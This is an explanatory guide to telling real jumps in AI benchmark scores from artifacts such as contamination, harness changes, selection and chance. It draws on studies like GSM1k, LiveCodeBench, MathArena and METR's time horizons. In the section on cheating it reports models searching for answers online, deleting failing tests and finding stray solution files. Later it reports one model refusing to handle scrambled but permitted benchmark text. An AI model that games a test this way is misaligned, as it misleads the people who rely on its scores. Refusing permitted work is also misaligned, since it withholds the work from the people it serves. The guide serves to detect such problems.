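# How to check whether an apparent jump in AI capability is real

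## How a score can jump without a gain in ability

A capability jump is a rise in what an AI model can do that is clearly larger than the earlier trend would predict. Most reports of such jumps rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. When a new model scores far above its predecessors, it may really be that much better, or the increase may be an artifact, meaning that it came from the test or the way someone ran it. A company that mistakes an artifact for a real jump may give a model work it cannot do, and one that dismisses a real jump may release a dangerous model without safeguards.

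### From questions to a score

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark's content into questions, an answer key, a rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and a procedure for combining the results into one number. Each question or task is called an item. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems and uses software tests to check whether the model's code solves each one.

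To produce a score, the evaluator puts each item into a prompt and sends it to the model, usually through a company's servers. For tasks that take many steps, the evaluator runs the model inside a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and limits. One limit is the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write during a task. A grader then marks the output. The grader can be a simple text-matching rule, a set of software tests or a second language model. Finally, the evaluator averages the marks, sometimes over several attempts at each item. Elicitation means everything evaluators do to draw out a model's best performance, from the wording of prompts to extra training.

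Evaluators can run the same benchmark in many different ways. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond. No two use the same prompt, and their default randomness settings range from none to full. These choices matter a great deal on longer tasks but little on a test as simple as GPQA-Diamond, where one model's average ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and settings. Chance alone could explain a difference of that size on 198 questions.

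### Rival explanations

The best-known possible cause is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, which Truong and colleagues read as a sign of memorisation. Inexact copies can also contaminate the data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on cheating by AI agents, cites earlier work in which paraphrased items got past filters that look for matching text. Information about a test can also leak without any of its items entering the training data. A developer who repeatedly tests new versions on the same hidden questions, and keeps those that score higher, gradually fits the model to those questions.

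A model can also score higher because it has practiced the kind of task a test uses, even if it has never seen the test's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. They don't regard it as malpractice, but it makes comparisons between models misleading. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones trained with the same computing power. The difference disappeared once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for this kind of training.

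A score can also change because the test setup changed. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service. If a developer runs its new model in a new harness with a larger token budget, but copies the old model's score from an earlier report, the difference in scores reflects both the change of model and the change of setup.

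A model can earn marks for a wrong answer that happens to match an error in the answer key, or for code that does not work but passes the software tests. Audits of SWE-bench have found problems of this sort.

Cheating means passing a test by exploiting the grader or finding the answers instead of doing the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, gives examples of models searching for benchmark answers online, removing software tests they fail, and finding solution files left in the test environment. A more capable model may be better at all of these, so its score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

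Pass-or-fail scoring can make a real but steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model passes only if it gets every one right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its pass rate rises from about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power) to about 60%.

Reporting only the best of several scores also inflates the result, because the best score partly reflects luck. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, members of the public vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 variants that Meta tested there privately before it released Llama 4. At the time, the site let some developers withhold results they did not like. If ten equally good variants each have an independent random error of 1.8 points, the best of them will score about 2.8 points above their true level on average.

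The top score on any leaderboard tends to be too high, even if nobody intends it, because picking the highest score favors entries that random error has pushed up. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified to show this, and estimates that the two tied leaders, at 79.2%, scored 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the questions secret doesn't remove this bias, because leaks don't cause it.

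The last explanation is chance with no selection at all, which has its own arithmetic below.

Most of these faults can also hide a real gain. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) describes a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, that often reached the right answer but scored 0 out of 200 because it did not end with the answer line the grader required. Anthropic found that as many as 6% of tasks in its runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Epoch AI found that models also lost marks when the companies hosting them returned cut-off or empty answers. In its tests, the hosts were noticeably worse at serving a newer model than an established one. Outside tests run in the first days after a release are therefore the most likely to produce scores that are too low.

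A benchmark also becomes less sensitive as scores approach the maximum. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks. In the post's simplified model, a result of 50% on the hardest private part of the mathematics test FrontierMath determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a result of 95% determines it only to within 4. Near the top of a benchmark's scale, a large improvement in ability can therefore raise the score by only a few percentage points.

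### How much chance can do

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random sample from all the questions its makers could have written. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For items marked right or wrong it is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. A model at 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. For the difference between two models tested independently, the errors add as squares, which gives about 2.5 points. By the usual 95% standard (1.96 standard errors) a gap has to reach about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

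Chance affects scores far more on small tests. If two models each score about 50% on a 30-item test, the standard error is about 9 points for each score and 13 for the difference between them, so even a 20-point gap could be luck. The research organisation METR faces the same problem when it estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval was so wide partly because the test had too few long tasks.

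Comparing two models item by item narrows the error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's may simply have been easier. If both sat the same exam, that excuse is gone. In symbols, the variance of the difference is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the last term is large when the two models find the same items hard.

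Suppose an old model solves 400 of 500 items and a new one solves 420, a gap of 4 percentage points. Calculated from the two totals alone, the standard error of the gap is about 2.4 points, so the result is compatible with chance. But suppose the item-level results show that the new model solved 50 items the old one failed, and failed 30 the old one solved. The models agree on the other 420 items, which add almost nothing to the uncertainty. The standard error then falls to about 1.8 points, and the same gap is statistically significant at the 95% level.

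Averaging over repeated attempts also helps, because a model often answers the same question differently each time. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points before the gap can be distinguished from chance. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

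The formulas assume that items are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that its true standard error was three times the naive one. Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also show that adding items does not reduce the variation from the choice of prompt and judge, so ordinary error bars are too narrow. Still, a rise from 40% to 70% on 500 items is about ten standard errors, which is large enough to rule out chance and leave only the other explanations.

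### Matching checks to explanations

No single check can settle why a score jumped, because each has its own faults. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they cannot run an experiment, and they respond with triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as combining several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. Applied to a jump in a score, this means keeping an explanation only if it predicts the results of checks prone to different errors.

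Suppose a model scores 75% on a public test where its predecessor scored 50%. If contamination caused the gain, most of it should disappear on newly written questions. If a better harness caused it, the gain should remain on new questions but shrink when the old model is run with the same harness. If the gain remains in both checks, neither cause alone fully explains it.

Two checks work best together when their errors run in opposite directions. For example, a standard harness may understate the ability of a new model that works best with its developer's own tools, while the developer's harness may overstate it. A jump that appears with both is hard to attribute to the choice of harness.

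Several analyses of the same results do not count as triangulation. Lawlor and colleagues warn that such analyses share any flaws in the data, so their agreement proves little. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) similarly warns that in AI, shared data or a shared model ancestry can make support look independent when it is not. Even two different benchmarks may share a fault. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that, in some cases, tests with the same format agreed more closely than tests of the same concept.

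The table matches each explanation with the checks that can expose it. The right-hand column may be more useful, because a jump can pass those checks and still be an artifact. A control benchmark is a second test of the same skill, and an altered item is a known one rewritten so that a memorised answer no longer helps.

| Explanation | Checks able to expose it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
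| Contamination | New or private questions; altered items; searches for memorised text; control benchmark | Repeat runs; a change of harness |
| Training on the test's format | Control benchmark in another format; equal practice for the older model; results in real use | New questions in the old format; searches for memorised text |
| Changed harness or budget | Both models re-run under the same conditions | New questions run in the new setup only |
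| Faulty items or graders | Audit of tasks and graders; control benchmark with another grader | Repeat runs; searches for memorised text |
| Cheating | Reading of transcripts; re-run without internet access or stray solution files | New questions with the same loophole |
| Pass-or-fail threshold | Continuous scores, such as partial credit | New questions with the same scoring rule |
| Best of many runs | Fresh run of the chosen model on fresh items; publication of all runs | Private questions; error bars on the winning score alone |
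| Chance | More items; repeat runs; item-by-item comparison | Audit of tasks and graders |

### Three separate questions

People who disagree about whether a jump is real are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether the score is correct, meaning that the model did the tasks and the grader marked them properly, whether the gain extends beyond the test, or whether it matters in practical use. Cheating and faulty graders make the score itself wrong. Contamination usually leaves the score correct, because the model did give the right answers, but it is a mistake to expect the model to do as well on other questions.

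*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the test. Whether such questions capture "reasoning", or whatever else the benchmark is named for, is a matter of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

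Usefulness has to be measured separately. A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take people four hours. METR points out that this does not mean people can hand such tasks over to it, since some work is not worth automating below a 98% success rate. METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, while much paid work depends on knowing a particular codebase or dealing with other people. Even if every test item is sound and every answer is marked correctly, a model's time horizon can double while the model saves its users much less than half their work.

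## Testing on new and private questions

The most direct check for contamination is to test a model on questions that cannot have been in its training data. Evaluators can use questions that first appeared after the model's training cutoff, which is the date of the newest material in its training data, or a private test set, whose questions and answers nobody has published. A real jump should also appear on either kind of question.

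### What each design assumes

A test with dated questions depends on an accurate training cutoff. Developers state the date themselves, and outsiders can rarely check it because few developers publish their training data. A model may also have more than one cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, notes that the main training data for the model Nemotron 3 Ultra end in September 2025, while the data for its later training extend to May 2026. Questions from early 2026 would postdate the first cutoff but not the second. Even finding a stated cutoff can be difficult. The review found none for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, but *BioStudyBench* (2026), a biomedical research test from the same month, lists developers' own cutoffs for models from the first three.

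A question's date matters just as much, because a problem may circulate before its official publication. *BioStudyBench* dates each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, including on preprint servers, and this rule removed 95 candidate papers.

A private test set doesn't have to be newer than a model's training data, but every test exposes it a little. To test a commercial model, evaluators usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep a copy. Repeated testing can also gradually fit a model to the hidden questions. A private set is therefore most trustworthy the first time evaluators use it on a developer's models.

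Both designs also depend on the fresh questions being as hard as the old ones. If the fresh questions are harder, that alone may explain a lower score.

### Why both models must take both sets

Suppose a new model scores 80 on a public benchmark and 62 on fresh questions, and the old model scores 60 and 55.

| | Old model | New model | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Fresh questions | 55 | 62 | 7 |
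| Drop from public to fresh | 5 | 18 | 13 |

The headline jump is 20 points, but only 7 of them appear on the fresh questions. The other 13 are unconfirmed.

Leaving out any of the four scores would make the result misleading. The old model's 5-point drop suggests that the fresh questions are somewhat harder. Without that comparison, the new model's 18-point drop might look like it came entirely from contamination. Comparing the new model's fresh score of 62 with the old model's public score of 60 would suggest almost no progress.

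A public benchmark can understate a real jump if the old model is the contaminated one. If the old model scored 70 on public questions and 50 on fresh ones, and the new model scored 75 on public questions and 70 on fresh ones, the gain would be 5 points on the public questions and 20 points on the fresh ones.

Subtracting one model's drop from the other's is a standard statistical method called difference-in-differences. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that it measures contamination correctly only if the comparison model has not seen the public questions and the change from one set to the other affects both models equally, apart from contamination. A very weak old model is a poor comparison because, if it fails nearly everything in both sets, its score can hardly fall when the questions get harder, and too much of the new model's drop will be mistaken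 for contamination.

A 13-point gain from contamination would not be unusual. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed an experiment called Hubble, in which researchers trained two otherwise identical models, adding test items to the training data of only one. One copy of an item raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by about 21, and 256 copies by about 40.

But an unconfirmed gain may still be real. The public set may contain more of the kind of problem at which the new model has improved. Chance also matters, especially when there are few fresh questions. With 500 fresh questions, the standard error of the 7-point gain is about 3 points if the two scores are independent. With 50, it is about 10 points, which is too large to confirm the gain or rule it out.

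### Newly written and dated questions in practice

In 2024 the company Scale AI tried this on GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. Scale AI matched the new problems to the old ones by the number of solution steps and the size of the answer (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

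Three checks suggested that the new problems were about as hard as the old ones from GSM8k. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8k existed scored about the same on both sets.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop. The leading models of the time showed hardly any. Even the affected models had real ability, since Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. But the leading models' results do not show that their training data were clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. They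 thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them before.

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, instead compared models' results on older and newer problems. They collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode, but almost none of those from September, when the model was released. OpenAI's GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its stated training cutoff.

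Harder problems are an unlikely explanation, because several other models showed no such drop over the same months. The drop was also mostly confined to LeetCode, and results on another site, AtCoder, stayed fairly level. Zhang and Stadie later repeated the analysis using models with 2025 cutoffs as a baseline. Those models may have seen all the problems, but their exposure should not change at any date in 2023 or 2024. Relative to them, GPT-4o's score fell by 9 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither score fell significantly at any other date tested.

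Mathematics competitions regularly produce new questions with known release dates. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models within hours or days of a competition. To check whether scores on older questions were inflated, it compares models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 edition than expected from the human results, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40% better. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

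New competition problems may closely resemble ones already published. Balunovic and colleagues found that similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems were already online, though most of the 8 were among the easier problems. Such semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words, can inflate scores even on new questions.

Competitions with known dates have also confirmed a very large gain. Models released before September 2024 scored below 10% on HMMT 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on MathArena, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 edition, which was held in February, after the model's stated cutoff of December 2025. Neither chance nor an easier edition could plausibly explain a rise that large.

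A test on which the best models score 97% has little room to show another jump. MathArena has therefore added questions from recent mathematics papers, with new versions every month, and GPT-5.5 scored 74% on them. The papers contain the answers, so the evaluators have to switch off web search. This prevents them from testing the models with all the tools that people normally use.

Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because they have no answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open as of August 2026. Each model gets a budget of $300 per problem, and a program checks its proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of the problems now have solutions, all dating from after the cutoffs of the models it had evaluated by late October. The problems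 are too hard to reveal small improvements, and once someone publishes a solution to one, it is no longer a clean test for later models.

*SWE-rebench* is an automated system that keeps collecting new programming tasks from public software projects. Its first results suggested that some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified might be inflated. By June 2026 it had collected 860 tasks. Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, describes them as monthly batches gathered after models' training cutoffs.

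A single batch is small, though. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports 57 tasks in the February 2026 update, with the top six models scoring between 61% and 65%. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* notes that the leading models were further apart on these tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, and treats this as a clue to how some of them got their scores. But a score on 57 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily produce both the spread and the order. More tasks would help, but *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that training cutoffs in mid-2026 leave only a few months of usable ones.

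### METR's public and private tasks

About 15% of the tasks that METR uses to estimate time horizons are public. In March 2026, METR recalculated its estimates without the public tasks. Most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10% in either direction, but the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

This looks like the pattern in the example above, with one new model losing far more than the others. METR traced the difference almost entirely to RE-Bench, a group of five public AI research tasks. On four of these, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had succeeded in between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in between 86% and 100%.

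Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks also involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 did particularly well on other tasks of that type. METR therefore suspects that a few tasks had a large effect on the estimate. This is plausible, but Anthropic supplied both the denial and the results on the other tasks.

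The comparison is inconclusive because removing the public tasks also removed all of RE-Bench. The remaining private tasks were a different mix of work, so the assumption that the two sets are equivalent does not hold. A better test would be to give both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 new private optimisation tasks.

### Why a missing drop proves little

Evaluators often compare a single model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. They take a drop as a sign of contamination and no drop as reassurance. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) object that the result depends heavily on how the test makers turn source material into questions.

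One study used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers dated May 2023 to June 2025, then tested eight models with different training cutoffs on them. If having seen the older papers helped the models, they should have scored lower on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. Instead, their scores on those questions were higher by 2.19 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. Scores fell in only 2 of the 16 combinations of model and subject.

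The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing terms from the abstracts of papers of the same kind. When another language model graded the answers, all the tested models did worse on papers from after their cutoffs. Scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on one collection of papers, and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three different models on another. Two other scoring methods gave mostly similar results.

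They also had o4-mini reword the LiveCodeBench problems, changing names and values but keeping the solution method. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop on the original problems, but it disappeared on the reworded ones.

A smaller experiment suggests that this is because rewriting makes it harder for a model to use what it has memorised. Zhang, Dev and colleagues took 40 papers from the public training data of an open model, OLMo 2, and used a technique that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. The technique ranked the source paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the model-written questions about the same papers.

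The lack of a drop in scores does not prove that the source material was missing from the training data, and *Test of Time* explicitly rejects that conclusion. Scores on the original wording could still be inflated, since rewriting may remove the advantage only from the new version. *Test of Time* also suggests that later papers may have produced easier questions, which could hide a drop caused by contamination. *InteractBench* (2026) reports no sharp break by year in six models' results on competitive programming problems. That makes one obvious kind of contamination less likely, but it doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

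A drop does not prove contamination either. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions about events after the models' cutoffs, so none of them could have memorised the outcomes. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model's knowledge goes out of date and tells it less about later events. Zhang and Stadie prove that evaluators cannot separate this effect from contamination using one model's scores alone, however many questions they ask. They need an outside reference, such as a second model.

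These objections mainly affect how to interpret the drop. In the example, the 13 unconfirmed points look suspicious only because the new model dropped further than the old one. The 7-point gain on fresh questions does not depend on why the scores dropped. It could still be partly an artifact if the questions are about recent facts, because the new model's training data end closer to the date of the test. This is less of a concern for arithmetic or programming puzzles.

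### Who holds private questions

When the questions are secret, the public has to trust whoever holds them. For example, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI also has the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI holds back for independent tests. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

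In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that the material would not be used in training. None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. But the 50 withheld solutions are better evidence than the agreement, because outsiders cannot verify a verbal agreement, and OpenAI could keep it and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model.

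Keeping questions private also makes their errors harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Only 12 of the 338 problems in the new version are public, so outside mathematicians had little chance to catch the mistakes. Such errors can hide a real jump, because an improved model may lose marks for correct answers.

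Cost and unequal access are further drawbacks. Balunovic and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam, another benchmark with private questions, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. They also note that the holders of private sets may give access to some companies and not others. Truong and colleagues add that an organisation may have a conflict of interest if it runs a private benchmark and also sells services to the companies it ranks.

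A test's makers can keep the questions secret but publish its design, including what the test is meant to measure, how scoring works and what evidence supports it. For example, the makers of the SAT, the American college admissions test, keep current questions confidential but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. But AI tests need stricter secrecy than school exams, because a developer's server receives the full text of every question, while a student remembers only a few.

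Test makers can also keep questions private for a limited time. When Zhang, Da and colleagues introduced GSM1k, they promised to publish all of it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with separate origins reached 95%. They kept back a few finished problems that they never sent to any developer. If the main set leaked during testing, evaluators could compare a model's scores on that set with its scores on the withheld problems.

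## Changing the wording, numbers or answers of known questions

Evaluators without private or recent questions can alter published ones instead, keeping the difficulty about the same. A real jump should still appear on the altered questions, as it should on private or recent ones.

### What each change defeats

A model may have memorised a question's exact text, its answer or the method for solving it. Most alterations defeat only some of these.

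| Alteration | Memory it defeats | Memory that can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or renamed variables | Exact wording | The answer, if the model still recognises the question |
| New numbers in a template | The answer | The method |
| Irrelevant added sentence | A fixed recipe that uses every number in the question | The answer, if the model ignores the addition |
| Reordered answer options | The letter of the correct option | The text of the correct option |
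| Reworded or replaced answer options | The text of the correct option | The underlying fact |
| Small edit that changes the correct method | The answer and the method | Methods from other problems |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval of earlier text, which typically works only if the wording has changed little. A thorough paraphrase should expose it. But a model may also have learned an answer in a form that doesn't depend on the exact words, and it could still recall that answer because a paraphrase doesn't change it.

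Evaluators usually change the numbers by turning a question into a template. They replace its names and numbers with variables, give each variable a range, and add conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A program can then produce as many versions as they want. *VAR-MATH* (2025) does this for problems from AIME and AMC, another American school competition. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) renames the variables in 1,051 problems in four ways without changing the mathematics. One way uses misleading names, such as "primeFieldOrder" for an ordinary real number.

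### One question altered three ways

Suppose ten people sit at a round table and a host picks three of them at random. How likely is it that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. The question and the last alteration below come from *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

| Version | Correct answer, and a competent model's | Model that memorised the answer | Model that memorised the method |
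|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded: three guests in a circle "side by side" | 1/12 | 1/12, if it recognises the question | 1/12 |
| Twelve people instead of ten | 3/55 | 1/12 | 3/55 |
| The three speak in a set order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Only the last version separates a competent model from one that has memorised the method. The order now matters, so there are 720 possible choices, of which 20 fit.

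Which wrong answer a model gives is also a clue. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reasons that a model relying on memory will tend to repeat the old answer even when an edit has changed the question's meaning. An answer of 1/12 to the last version is therefore more suspicious than another wrong answer. When Huang and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that version 20 times, it failed half the time, and in 30% of the failures it had fallen back on the original problem.

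### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test with new numbers. It turned 100 questions from GSM8k into templates, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. Most models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to 79.1% and OpenAI's o1-preview from 96% to 92.7%, but GPT-4o scored almost the same, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

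Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences to the questions. In one question, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such sentences added, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%. They hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

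The main objection is that an altered question may be ambiguous or harder than the original, so a drop in accuracy need not mean memorisation. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) pointed out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the one template shown in full replaced a total of 62 toys with a number between 100 and 500, and models make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, by 4.5 points on this template. Its actual drop over all 100 templates was 5.9 points.

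Mirzadeh and colleagues also did not fully account for chance. They tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, treating the original as exact, but a score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that their results would not be significant under these assumptions, but did not accept that this undermined their main argument.

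Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the open models and compared each question with its own variants, which is a more sensitive test. Eight models showed a significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Only two models had changes that the researchers could explain only by learned patterns. The drop in GSM-Symbolic was real for some small models, but it is weak evidence about language models in general.

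### An edit that breaks the old method

MATH-Perturb starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems. It creates two new versions of each, one with a simple edit that the original method still solves and one with a hard edit that requires a different method. Both edits change the answer.

Simple edits barely changed the scores of the strongest of the 18 models. For example, o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original questions and 95% after simple edits, but 78.5% after hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67%, 62% and 39.4% on the same three sets.

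The simple edits could still expose memorisation where it was likely. MATH has one set of problems for training models and another for testing them. MetaMath-13B, an older open model, solved 32% of the original problems from the training set but only 7% after simple edits. On problems from the test set, it solved 5% before the edits and 8% after. Most of its apparent ability on the training problems was specific to the published versions.

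The drop after hard edits is more difficult to interpret, because Huang and colleagues deliberately made those problems harder. To look for memorisation, they read 20 wrong answers and checked whether the model had ignored the edit or applied the old method without checking that it still worked. They estimated that such memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These are rough figures from a small sample, but they show that a model that solves a problem with new numbers may still be using a memorised method.

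### Whether the drops persist

The large drop in scores after adding irrelevant sentences seems to have come mostly from faulty questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a test with new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable sentences, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them irrelevant. One rejected sentence mentioned that an item had cost €12 "last month", so the question had two possible prices.

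With all the sentences included, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. With only the 117 questions, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o lost between 0 and 2 points, which chance could explain. GPT-4o is the same model that did badly in 2024, so progress since then cannot explain the smaller drop. However, 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. The judge was a language model, and may have rejected the sentences that mislead language models.

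Some newer reasoning models also cope with much stranger changes of form. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 reversible changes to AIME problems, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo them. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some open models. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, almost entirely because the model refused to process the scrambled text. Someone who looked only at the score could have wrongly concluded that the model had memorised the original problems.

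A small drop in score here doesn't rule out contamination either, because a model that undoes the change can still answer the original problem from memory.

Ordinary typing errors can still lower a model's score. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 97% to 93% with one kind of typo and to 82% with another. Its thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, lost more from keyboard errors than its standard mode, about 15 points on average over the tests. This weakness matters in real use, where people make typos, but it is weak evidence of memorisation.

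### Separating memory from difficulty

Evaluators can partly answer the difficulty objection by giving people both the original and altered questions and comparing their times or success rates, as Scale AI did for its new arithmetic problems. It is not enough for experts to confirm the new answers, which was the main purpose of the cross-checks in MATH-Perturb, because an altered question can have a correct answer and still take longer to solve.

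As with fresh questions, they can also compare the new model's drop with that of an older model, ideally one that predates the benchmark.

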